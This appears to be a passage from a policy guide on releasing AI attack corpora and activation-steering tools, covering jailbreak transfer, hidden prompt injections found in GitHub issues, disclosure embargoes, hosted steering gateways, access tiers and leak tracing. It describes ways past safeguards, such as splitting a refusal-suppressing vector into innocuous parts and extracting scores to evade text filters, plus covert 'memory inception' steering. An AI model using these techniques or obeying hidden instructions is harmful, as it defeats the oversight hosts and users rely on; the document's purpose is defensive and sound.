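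Even so, writing new attacks was more effective than reusing old ones. With ten fresh attempts, the attacker beat the same defences on Llama for 12% to 31% of the requests. This took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, and all eight runs took about 165 hours. Keeping the corpus private would do little to slow anyone able to set up such an attack. The prompts would mainly help people who cannot do this, and most of those prompts would fail on a different model.

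The low transfer rate also weakens the case for openness, because an attack that rarely works beyond the model and defence it was written for is a poor test of anyone else's defence. High transfer would make a corpus both more useful to defenders and more dangerous. A publisher who wants to cite low transfer as a reason for release should replay each attack several times, in both directions between models, and include a hosted model if its terms allow this.

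### Whether publishing attacks leads to real ones

Security researchers face a similar question when they decide whether to publish exploits, working programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Young and Moody cite research on software to support the expectation that disclosure leads to repairs. That expectation is a good reason to tell people about a weakness, but it isn't evidence that they also need a working attack. A prompt needs no installation, so misuse could follow publication faster than it does with many exploits.

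Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for instructions hidden from human readers but visible to AI agents. Researchers had been publishing demonstrations of such attacks since 2025, but the search found only 43 real ones, or one in 3.3 million items. The true number of attacks is higher, because the search did not cover those written in plain sight. Still, publication had not led to a large number of hidden attacks.

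Most of the attacks targeted projects whose agents had already been the subject of public research. That research may have influenced the attackers' choice of targets, or attackers and researchers may both have chosen these projects because they were well known. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Nakibly and Babo had good reasons to publish the attacks unaltered. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, so the release mostly made them easier to find. Defenders could also protect themselves by removing hidden comments before a model reads the text. Of the five models the team tested, four ignored every attack and a small, fast one followed eight, but none of the attacks worked once the comments were removed. However, this also removes the legitimate instructions that many projects give their own agents in hidden comments.

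A collection of attacks can also harm the people who download it. If a researcher opens the files with an AI coding agent, the agent may follow the instructions inside. Nakibly and Babo warn users never to give the attacks to an agent that can take actions. A publisher can add some protection by storing the attacks in an encoded file, separate from the documentation that an agent is likely to read first.

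### Embargoes and coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a weakness privately to whoever can fix it and publish the details after an agreed delay, called an embargo. This approach suits a hosted model because the provider controls the running copy and can protect every user with one update. The attack may therefore no longer work by the time it becomes public.

Chao and colleagues gave their attack records to leading AI companies before publishing them. Their results also suggest that a provider can block a known attack. The template that succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna failed every time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the team thought that OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so popular. That explanation is uncertain, because the template also failed every time on the open-weight Llama 2. Either way, people who had downloaded Vicuna still had a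 model on which the template worked.

Blocking only the exact text of an attack is a weak fix, because an attacker can reword it. Before the embargo ends, the researcher should try several new versions of the attack on the updated model. If they work, the provider needs a broader change, such as a check on the model's answers.

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three companies whose models the attacks worked on, because the general approach was already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. That is a reasonable basis for not reporting the approach. But the paper withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they could help misusers, and prompts that useful would also help the companies as test cases. Anyone who withholds working attacks on a hosted model should normally send them to its provider.

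An embargo can do less to protect downloaded weights than hosted models, because developers can't update the copies people already have. It can still give several groups time to prepare.

| Who learns of the attack early | What they can do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Train the next version to resist | Every copy of the current version |
| Companies that run the model for customers | Add filters and checks around it | Copies that people run privately |
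| Providers of other hosted models | Test whether the attack works on theirs and fix it | Little, if the fix is broad enough |
| Makers of software that the attack could help to break into | Repair their own product | Users who do not install the update |

The second group could use the defences that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, because none of them changes the weights. The strongest combination made successful attacks much rarer on both models, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test designed to provoke wrong refusals, the rate rose from 8% to 26% on Llama and from 10% to 20% on Qwen. Advance notice can therefore help companies that host open-weight models, but it won't protect them completely.

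The publisher should agree at the start on when the embargo will end, based on how long these companies need to add a filter. Training a new model takes far longer, and waiting for it would delay other defenders without protecting copies of the old one. An embargo is unnecessary if the attack works only on open-weight models and a copy of the same model with its safeguards removed is already easy to find, because it would only delay researchers who want to check the attack.

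## Running a hosted demo or an inference gateway

A publisher that hosts a steering tool runs the model on its own machines and lets other people use it over the internet. Hosting is a separate decision from releasing the files, even when anyone can download the model. It can help people who couldn't use the files themselves, including some who would misuse the tool. But it also lets the publisher record and limit what users do, and shut the service down.

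### What a host adds to public weights

Large open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) says that most academics cannot in practice use models above about 100 billion parameters. Published research reflects this barrier. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sampled 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available.

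People who want to misuse a model face the same barrier. Free access to a model with 405 billion parameters therefore helps them more than free access to one with 8 billion, which they could already run on a good home computer.

A host can also spare users the skilled work of choosing which features to steer and how strongly, which someone who downloads a feature dictionary has to do alone. Ember, a hosted service that Goodfire launched in December 2024, had an Auto Steer mode that made these choices from a short description of the wanted behaviour.

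The host has to answer for what the model writes. If a visitor steers a hosted model into producing a threat, the text comes from the host's machine, and complaints will go to the host. In its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Neuronpedia makes users responsible for their own actions and asks them not to hold the site liable. But someone harmed by an output may never have agreed to those terms.

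The main advantage of hosting is that it gives the host the control that structured access depends on. Bau contrasts this with Stable Diffusion, whose developer could not recall the model after people used it to make sexual images of children. With open weights, this control covers only people who depend on the host. A host should therefore be strictest where it adds the most to what users could do without it, which is usually with very large models and interfaces that are very easy to use.

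### One request through a gateway

Suppose a student uploads a vector, labels it "formal tone", and wants to use it to steer a hosted copy of Llama 3.3 70B. A gateway can apply six controls to the request.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous use, and further use of a banned account | Stolen keys, and new accounts where sign-up is easy |
| Permitted model | Use of models that the host has not approved | Misuse of an approved model |
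| Permitted intervention | Features and vectors known to weaken refusal | Untested combinations, and harmful effects that the check does not cover |
| Output filter | Much of the openly harmful text | Text that is harmful only in context, and results that are not text |
| Log | Nothing by itself, but it lets the host investigate | Anything the host does not record or never looks at |
| Rate limit | Bulk generation and long series of attempts | A single harmful answer, or one person with many accounts |

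An identity check is weak if people can easily sign up under a new identity. Neuronpedia suggests that users worried about privacy log in with a throwaway GitHub account, but this also lets a banned user return within minutes. According to NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation*, the German university computing centre can refuse or revoke a key at any time. Revocation works better if the person cannot simply register again.

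The intervention is the hardest part to judge. A user can label any vector "formal tone", so the gateway has to examine the vector itself. It could measure the vector's similarity to the direction that suppresses refusal, the check that worked for Aidakhmetov and colleagues. But it has to check the total change, because several acceptable vectors can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the direction that suppresses refusal is (1, 0) and a user combines (0.10, 0.995) with (0.10, −0.995). Each vector has a similarity of only 0.10 to that direction, about as much as a harmless vector might have, but their sum is (0.20, 0), which points in exactly that direction.

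Neuronpedia offers three ways to apply a steering vector. The default adds it to the activations, another rescales the part of the activations that lies along it, and the third stops the activations from going past a set value. A check designed for addition may give the wrong result for the other two.

Output filters have a similar gap, because some services return numbers instead of text. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user requests the model's scores for every possible next word, then looks up the highest-scoring word on their own computer. A filter on the server that only checks text would miss this output, so the host would have to reconstruct the text first or restrict which values users can save.

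A gateway should count a request against the rate limit before running the model, because a request rejected afterwards has already used the processors. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour. This stops one user from occupying the service but still allows ten attempts at each of 24 harmful requests an hour. Bayoumi and colleagues found that ten attempts with fresh prompts succeeded far more often than one attempt with a public prompt. A host could slow down only accounts whose outputs the filter has flagged several times.

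### How many flags a filter produces

Even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives 20,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it would flag 18 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 20,000 × 0.001 = 20
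- True flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False flags: 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200

Only 18 of about 218 flags, or one in 12, are correct. If a person needs three minutes to review each flag, the reviews take almost 11 hours a day. If the gateway blocks every flagged request automatically, it rejects 200 legitimate ones a day and still misses two harmful ones.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
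|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 10% of requests are harmful | 1,800 | 180 | 91% |

The last case could arise on a demo that invites visitors to attack the model. The flags are mostly correct, but they are weak evidence of intent, because a researcher measuring refusal sends the same harmful requests as someone misusing the model. Blocking every flagged request would make the demo useless for the work it was built for.

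Counting flags by account can help reviewers find misuse. Suppose 1,000 accounts send the 20,000 requests, 20 each, and two of them send ten harmful requests each. Those two accounts would each get about nine flags that day, while an ordinary account would average one false flag every five days. A reviewer who looks only at accounts with at least five flags in a day would find both accounts and almost no others.

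This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but they would cluster on people who study safety, and the host would need to recognise those people. A misuser could also spread requests over several accounts. The host has to measure the filter's error rates on steered text, because a filter tested on ordinary answers may do worse when steering has changed the style or damaged the grammar.

### Ember and its missing features

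Ember let users steer Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B through features from Goodfire's dictionaries. According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content, filtered user inputs and model outputs, and considered requests from safety researchers for access to the removed features.

Goodfire reports that it removed about 30% of the features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for the 70-billion one. These figures include dead features, which are almost never active and so have little use. The figures are therefore only an upper limit on the share of features Goodfire considered harmful. They also don't show that the smaller model had more harmful concepts, since dead features could explain most of the difference. A publisher that reports such a figure should count harmful and dead features separately.

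The filter seems to have targeted offensive text more than severe risks. Goodfire said most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content and came from the user conversations it had trained the dictionaries on. It did not believe that openly releasing dictionaries for the leading open models would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. That argument was reasonable in December 2024 but would need rechecking for a model like GLM-5.3.

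Goodfire also filtered the dictionaries that people can download, although a filter protects less there than on a hosted service. On the model cards for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire says that it removed "toxic features" before the release and that safety researchers can ask for them. Neither card states how many features were removed, so the features missing from the downloads may differ from those missing from Ember.

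The omission matters for research as well as safety. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) does not mention the filtering. A researcher who relied on the announcement could search for a concept, find no feature and wrongly conclude that the autoencoder had not learned one. Any publisher that filters a dictionary should say so wherever it describes the release, and ideally list the removed feature numbers without their labels.

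A host can also use steering to protect itself. Goodfire described a version of the model that detected attempts to get around its safeguards and then turned up its refusal feature. The company reported greater resistance to such attacks with no loss of performance. But if users can steer the same model, the host should test whether their interventions cancel its own.

When Goodfire retired Ember, about 14 months after the launch, its input and output filters ended too, but people could still steer with its features on Neuronpedia, under different rules. This helped researchers, whose experiments would otherwise have depended on a service that no longer existed. But a host that has released the files behind its service cannot count on ending a use by shutting the service down.

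### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers much more freedom than Ember did, letting users read and change almost any step of a model's computation. It is free to use. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama 3.1 405B.

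Users write their experiments with NNsight, a programming library that turns the experiments into intervention graphs. An intervention graph is a list of operations with links showing which values go into each operation.

1. The user writes code that names a model, a prompt, and the values to read or change.
2. NNsight records these instructions as a graph instead of running them immediately, and sends the graph to NDIF.
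3. NDIF runs the model. At points that the user has chosen, "getters" copy values from the model into the graph and "setters" put new values back.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the user marked for saving.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and when the graph sets three numbers inside one layer to 10, the model continues with "lie". The graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass.

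This design lets many people share one running model. Garçon, an internal research system at Anthropic, let researchers attach any code to a model. That code could interfere with other people's work, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. On NDIF, interventions are temporary and users work with a copy of the parameters, so nobody can permanently change the model for everyone else.

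Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this "safe co-tenancy". It protects users from one another but doesn't protect the public from harmful outputs, since a valid graph can still add a vector that suppresses refusal. The team warns that its tools could enable abuse and urges people to monitor how they are used. The graph format should make monitoring easier, because each graph fully specifies the user's intervention and a host can store it with the request.

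NDIF largely lets each model's provider decide who may use the model. Before sending a request, a user must download an outline of the model from Hugging Face, where the provider controls access. NDIF therefore doesn't have to approve each person for each model. This works well when providers check applicants, but someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed could admit everyone. NDIF also offers to load models on demand, including checkpoints. A host that offers this needs its own list of acceptable checkpoints or a test of how often they refuse.

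NDIF's sign-up rules are not entirely clear. *Get Started* offers a free key and describes all the models as "open for public use", but *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, who must create an account through an academic login service. Researchers elsewhere can still run NNsight on their own hardware. A browser version, Workbench, lets people run experiments without writing code, which makes the account check more important.

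A host that keeps some weights private has to prevent users from copying them through the service. Bau proposes limiting outgoing data so that all users together would need months or years to copy a very large closed model. The same limit could protect an altered checkpoint that a publisher hosts but does not release. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying it at one gigabyte a day would take 140 days.

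A data limit cannot protect a steering vector, because the vector is too small (4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B). Users who can read the activations at the steered layer with and without steering can subtract one from the other to get the vector times its strength. A publisher that wants to demonstrate a vector without releasing it has to return only text.

### Neuronpedia and the Assistant Axis demo

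On Neuronpedia, signed-in visitors can add their own vectors, each with a model, a layer and a default strength. The site shows the model's normal answer next to the steered one, which makes side effects easier to notice and makes clear that someone has altered the second answer.

Neuronpedia's terms are very short. The main rules are "Don't do illegal stuff" and "Don't be mean", and the site threatens to ban people who abuse or harm other users. The operators added that they were not sure how anyone could use the site for anything illegal. They last updated the terms in January 2025 and have since added Llama 3.3 70B, which answers some dangerous requests even without steering. People may actually read terms this short, but safety researchers can't tell from them whether harmful test prompts are welcome, which the operators could clarify by adding a sentence.

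For some models, Neuronpedia publishes feature pages without letting visitors run the model. In May 2026, live inference was off on its *Qwen3.5-27B* page, which had a button for requesting it. The reason may have been cost rather than caution. Visitors can still explore what features seem to represent without the host generating any new text.

In January 2026 Neuronpedia and Anthropic launched a demo of the Assistant Axis, the direction that Lu and colleagues found for a model's default helpful manner. Visitors chat with two versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One is the model as Meta released it, and the other adds a safeguard called activation capping, which intervenes only when the model drifts too far from its default manner. The demo therefore does not offer visitors a weakened model.

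The demo shows harmful answers because visitors could not otherwise see what capping prevents. One example refers to self-harm. Anthropic warns that the content may be distressing, says that vulnerable people should not view it, asks visitors not to distribute it and links to a directory of crisis services. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning for this example and names it so that readers can avoid it.

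These measures suit the risk fairly well, since the person most likely to be harmed is the visitor, but a warning cannot keep out someone who is drawn to the material. The request not to distribute it is also hard to reconcile with Neuronpedia's sharing function. Chanin and colleagues invite visitors to attack the capped model with their own chats and share the results. The purpose is good, because outsiders may find failures that the developers missed, but some shared chats will contain what Anthropic asked people not to pass on. A host could keep the harmful example behind a separate click, shorten the harmful answer and turn off sharing for that page. It could also give visitors a private way to report successful attacks.

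### What to log

A host needs records to investigate misuse, but those records can expose unpublished research. A logged prompt and vector together may reveal a whole research idea to anyone who runs the service. Bau notes that companies are reluctant to show their data and innovations to model developers that might compete with them, and argues for neutral hosts.

Neuronpedia stores the results of searches and steering requests for a different reason, so that it can show them again without recomputing them. Other visitors cannot browse them unless the user shares a link, and users can ask by email to have their data deleted. The site also lets researchers export the explanations that users contribute, with email and IP addresses left out. Jetstream2's *Inference Service Overview* promises that the academic service processes prompts and answers only in its own data centre and sends them to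 nobody else. That rules out one source of leaks, but users also need to know who inside the organisation can read the records and when it deletes them.

A host does not have to keep everything for the same length of time. The periods below are examples.

| Record | What it shows an investigator | What it reveals about the research | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time and model | Who sent the request | Little | 1 year |
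| Feature numbers, vector or graph | How the user changed the model | The method | 90 days |
| Prompt and answer | Whether the result was harmful | Often the whole idea | 30 days, or longer if flagged |

Storing the interventions takes little space. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each is about 8 kilobytes, so 20,000 requests a day produce about 160 megabytes. Storing only a hash would be more private, but a tiny change to the vector would give a completely different hash, so the host could no longer recognise near-copies.

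With the filter from the earlier example, the host would keep about 1% of prompts and answers beyond 30 days. It would delete the rest, including the two harmful requests that the filter misses each day. If a victim complains within a month, the host can still look for the text. After that, it has only the account and, for a while, the intervention on record. A service where serious harm could take longer to come to light needs to keep text for longer, and should tell users so before they send anything.

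### Choosing not to host

Some teams release code and leave others to run it. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering method that turns a written reminder into stored entries that selected layers of the model can read. The reminder influences the answers but never appears in the conversation. On the Qwen model in the study, it took effect midway through a conversation more reliably than a visible instruction did, but the quality of the answers was somewhat lower.

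The same property would let someone hide an instruction that users could normally see. Liu and colleagues therefore released only research code, evaluation material and benchmark files, which may need more work before deployment. They recommend that anyone who uses such methods in practice tell providers and users about it, control access, keep audit logs and have a person review the system before release.

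This advice fits the risk well because the host may be the one who misuses the tool. A company could use a hidden reminder to make its chatbot favour a product, and a log of the visible conversation would look normal. An audit log therefore has to include the stored reminder, and someone outside the team that wrote the reminder has to be able to read it. But anyone who downloads the code can ignore these recommendations. The need for more work may not be much of an obstacle either, since the researchers ran their own Qwen experiments on vLLM, a common program for serving models.

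A small team is often better off not hosting, because someone has to review flags, answer complaints and pay for processors for as long as the service runs. But without hosting, the team gives up the chance to see how people use its tool. If it mainly wants to show readers what steering looks like, it can publish recorded answers instead. With 20 prompts and nine positions on a strength slider, a web page needs only 180 answers. Visitors can move the slider as in a live demo, and the team can read every answer before publishing it.

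## Setting access tiers and vetting requests

A publisher can share a file with some people on conditions, instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it from everyone. A few access tiers are enough for most projects. Each tier needs its own terms and somebody to enforce them, so a small team that creates six tiers will probably neglect some of them.

### Four tiers and a rule for choosing

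| Tier | What a person does to get access | What the publisher can do afterwards | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing | Publish corrections | Steering library, harmless vector |
| Terms accepted | Logs in, leaves an email address and accepts the terms | Contact users and block further downloads | Prompts that users must promise not to train on |
| Approved person | Explains who they are and why they need the file | The same, and possibly trace a leaked copy | Attack prompts that work on several models |
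| Supervised use | Runs experiments on the publisher's machines | Record, limit and stop the use | The private half of a test collection |

To assign an item, the publisher can go through four questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Can anyone already download an equivalent? Then make the item public.
2. Would one leaked copy do serious harm or make the file useless? Then offer supervised use only, or withhold the file.
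3. Could someone with little skill misuse it straight away? Then approve each person.
4. Does the publisher need to contact users or hold them to conditions? Then require them to accept terms.

If every answer is "no", the item can be public. A vector that suppresses refusal in Llama 3.3 70B stops at the first question, because a published method already removes nearly all of that model's refusals. The same kind of vector for a new model whose refusals nobody has removed stops at the third question, and can move to the public tier once a copy of the model without refusals is easy to find. A package of several files needs the strictest tier that any of them requires.

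### What carries over from schemes for whole models

Most proposals for graded access are about whole models, and many assume that the developer still controls the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort access by what a researcher can do: sample a model's answers, train it further, inspect its internals, modify them, or see background material such as training data. They reviewed 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers and found that interpretability needed the most access to a model's internals. They recommend that developers give each researcher only the access a project requires and reserve the most sensitive kinds for people they trust more.

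Anyone with suitable hardware already has all these abilities on an open-weight model, apart from access to unpublished background material. The publisher can still apply the principle of minimum access to its own files. For example, someone who only wants to recalculate a success rate does not need the harmful outputs. Bucknall and Trager also point out that a person can modify a model's internals without being able to inspect them. A supervised user could therefore try a withheld vector at several strengths and receive only the resulting text.

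*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), assesses the risks of different types of access to closed models. Its Access–Risk Matrix pairs types of access with dangers such as theft of the model, loss of its safeguards and accidental exposure, and rates most combinations as low, medium or high. The riskiest type is permission to change a model's internals, including its activations. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the team calls them indicative.

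A publisher of steering tools can't copy these ratings directly, because a high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without the access in question, and everyone can already change the internals of an open-weight model. The ratings for evaluation data are more relevant, because such data resembles an attack corpus. Hurel and colleagues place access to evaluation data among the least risky types overall but give it a high rating for accidental exposure. They also warn that stolen credentials and access that outlasts the approved period make other threats worse for every type of access. Both problems apply equally to a gated vector.

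Two other proposals set out degrees of openness for models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that openness increase with demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open under this proposal. Developers would offer the riskiest models that have clear scientific value only to researchers whose credentials they had verified. They could let other people experiment with these models in closed environments, without access to the weights.

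Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier systems. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its use and safety record. The highest rating decides:

**tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)**

A system with ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 2 therefore belongs in tier 3. A developer cannot lower the tier by declaring a harmless purpose. A system that has not yet been shown to be safe may go one tier higher until there is evidence that it is.

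These last two rules also suit tools. The name "safety vector" does not justify a more open tier, since a user can reverse the vector's sign, and a publisher can keep an untested vector in a stricter tier until someone has measured its effect on refusal. But neither proposal works for tools unless the publisher first checks what is already public.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers because no outside party verifies the ones developers assign themselves. Such a body is unlikely to review a release as small as a single steering vector, so the publisher can ask someone outside the project to answer the four questions independently, and publish the reasons for the final choice of tier.

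### Gates on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes two kinds of gate, which also apply to models. With automatic approval, the default, anyone with an account who agrees to share their username and email address gets the files immediately. With manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it. Automatic approval fits the "terms accepted" tier and manual approval fits the "approved person" tier, so a publisher who leaves the default on grants access without vetting requests.

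The publisher can add questions to the form, including text fields, tick boxes and a list of countries. Applicants fill these in themselves, so the publisher has to check any answer that matters. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals; a laboratory with five people on a project therefore needs five approvals. The publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice, but this only stops further downloads.

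Rejected applicants cannot apply again through the form, so the publisher should leave a promising but incomplete application pending and ask for the missing details by email.

Some publishers ask for much more than others. *BELLS Jailbreak Dataset* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) contains 6,406 prompts for testing safeguards and is part of a project by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. The publishers give access only to identifiable people whose specific need no other dataset would meet. They decline applications written in half sentences or bullet points.

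Requiring a specific need is useful because applicants have to explain what public material lacks. The writing rule is weaker because a chatbot can turn a vague idea into polished paragraphs. The terms also forbid using the data to "cause harm or jailbreak models". Taken literally, this could stop a researcher from testing whether a steered model still refuses the prompts. Forbidding attacks on systems that the applicant has no permission to test would be clearer.

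*GuidedBench*, which contains 200 test cases, requires much less, asking only for a brief description of the intended use. *JailbreakQR* has fields for an institutional email address and an ORCID, a number that identifies a researcher, but people who lack either can enter "PLACEHOLDER". The AI security service 0DIN divides its collection by content. Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* that the general data includes details such as the affected model and the type of weakness, while a vetted subset also contains the prompts that worked.

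### Deciding on a request

Reviewers should ask for evidence that a person needs a file and will store it safely, because a job title alone doesn't show either.

| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is applying? | A reply from an address on a laboratory's or project's website, or a referee whom the publisher can contact | A name typed into a form, or an ORCID alone, since anyone can register one |
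| Why this file? | The planned experiment, and why public files are not enough | A general interest in AI safety |
| Who else will have it? | A list of named people, each with their own approval | "My research group" |
| Where will it be, and until when? | A particular machine or storage service and a deletion date | A promise to follow good practice |

Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of a company's research could weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each request. A small team could have two people decide, one of them from outside the project. The outsider is especially important when the applicant is a competitor or critic, because the publisher may want to refuse for reasons unrelated to misuse.

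There is little public evidence on how many applicants succeed, how long they wait or how many never hear back. Waibl and colleagues publish neither an approval rate nor a deadline for decisions, and Hugging Face sets no time limit for manual approval. A request can also stall when access requires two separate approvals. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao described getting Meta's approval to use its models for academic research but still being unable to download them because of the separate gate on Hugging Face. One person's experience doesn't show how common the problem is, but a publisher can avoid it by using only one form.

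Publishers could easily supply better figures. Hugging Face's access report lists each request's status and when it arrived, so publishers can calculate an approval rate and find requests that have waited too long. To measure how long decisions take, they have to record the decision dates separately.

A small team could promise a decision within two weeks and give a contact address for people who hear nothing. Rejected applicants also need an address for appeals, because they can't use the form again. Someone who didn't make the first decision should read the appeal, and if it succeeds, the publisher can change the applicant's status manually. The team also has to decide who will take over when the person who handles requests leaves. If nobody does, new applicants won't be able to get the file.

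### How the chance of a leak grows

Each approved person is another possible source of a leak. If *n* people hold a file and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, then:

**chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that one holder does not leak the file, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that none of the *n* holders do. With ten holders and a 1% chance of a leak from each, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which leaves about a 10% chance of a leak.

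| Holders | 1% each, over one year | 1% each, over three years | 0.1% each, over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 1% |
| 60 | 45% | 84% | 6% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% | 18% |

The 1% rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the file and who holds it. The formula also treats holders as independent and equally careful, although one laboratory with a badly configured server could account for most of the risk. Even so, the calculation shows that a modest programme can quickly become unsafe. With 20 approvals a year, a file has 60 holders after three years and 200 after ten, unless earlier holders delete their copies.

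Özcan and colleagues recommend UK Biobank, which stores health data from volunteers, as one model for verified access. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, it has approved more than 20,000 scientists. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking data in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 86%.

UK Biobank has had many leaks. It first found participants' data on a public code repository in 2022, and later confirmed that researchers had accidentally published data on dozens of occasions, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. Other leaks were deliberate. UK Biobank (2026) describes a postgraduate at a Chinese hospital who was not registered on the hospital's approved project. The student used a registered colleague's credentials to export data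 and offered it for sale online. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought it.

Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to Hurel and colleagues. The approved tier therefore delays and limits the spread of a file, but is unlikely to keep it secret for many years. A publisher should use it only for files whose eventual leak would be tolerable.

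The publisher can reduce the risk by approving fewer people or by making each leak less likely. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular checks of who still has access, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. An expired login does not delete a downloaded file, so the number of holders falls only when people delete their copies. Since April 30, 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool on new files before posting code on GitHub. It also requires them to declare their accounts on public code repositories. A small project could give each holder a short script to run before publishing any code, which would search for the file's canary string.

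Most of this arithmetic doesn't apply to supervised use if users cannot take the file away. Preventing that requires checking what leaves the machines as well as who logs in. UK Biobank already has an online research platform, but when Digital Health reported on the sale listings, the automated check to stop participants' data from leaving the platform was still in development and planned for completion around the end of 2026.

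### Tracing a leaked copy

If each copy has its own canary string, the publisher can tell which copy leaked. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) use this method in *EA-Graph* to protect a test for AI coding agents. They publish the test's design, procedure and analysis code, but share the generated programs and answers only on justified request. Each approved archive contains a string unique to the requester.

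If one of 60 copies appears on a public website and all of them carry the same string, the publisher has 60 possible sources and may have to suspend the whole programme. With individual strings, it can question one holder and leave access open for the other 59. Holders may also be more careful if they are told that their copies are traceable. As a hypothetical example, halving each holder's yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the yearly chance of at least one leak among 60 holders from 45% to 26%.

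A holder who finds the string can delete it, and two holders who compare their copies will find it quickly. A less obvious mark uses the order of the records. Each pair of neighbouring records can be swapped or left alone, so eight pairs give 2⁸, or 256, versions of the file, which is enough for 200 holders. Deleting the string leaves this mark intact, but completely shuffling the records removes it. Changing the wording of prompts would be harder to undo, but it could also change how well the attacks work, and holders would then no longer be running the same test. A steering vector can be marked with tiny changes to its numbers, though rounding may remove them.

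A mark can show which copy was leaked, but not who leaked it. In the UK Biobank case, it would have pointed to the registered colleague rather than the student who used that person's credentials. The publisher should therefore ask how the file got out before accusing the holder. The publisher may also never find a copy that people share privately.

### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people whose credentials are easy to check, who often work at well-known institutions in rich countries. Asking for an institutional email address puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. Informal access favours people who know whom to contact. For example, in the online discussion *Model access for third-parties* (2026), one commenter recalls that outsiders could have got access to an early version of GPT-4 by sending a message on Slack.

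Restrictions on tools for open-weight models may hurt academics more than company researchers. In the sample that Bucknall and Trager collected in April 2023, 10 of 18 academic papers studied only open models, compared with 7 of 37 company papers. Companies mostly used their own models. The sample is small and old, but most academics still have no private frontier model to study. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that found a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2024 and linked it indirectly to the availability of open AI tools.

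Supporters of tiers reply that most material can stay open. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and say that a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it. The reply is stronger for steering tools, because under the first of the four questions, anything with a public equivalent is open to everyone. The objection remains serious for files that need approval.

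The placeholder in *JailbreakQR* lets people without an institution apply, but a dishonest applicant can use it too. Publishers would do better to accept a public code project, a referee or a short video call as evidence. Someone with no track record could begin with supervised use, where a mistaken approval does less damage than it would with a download.

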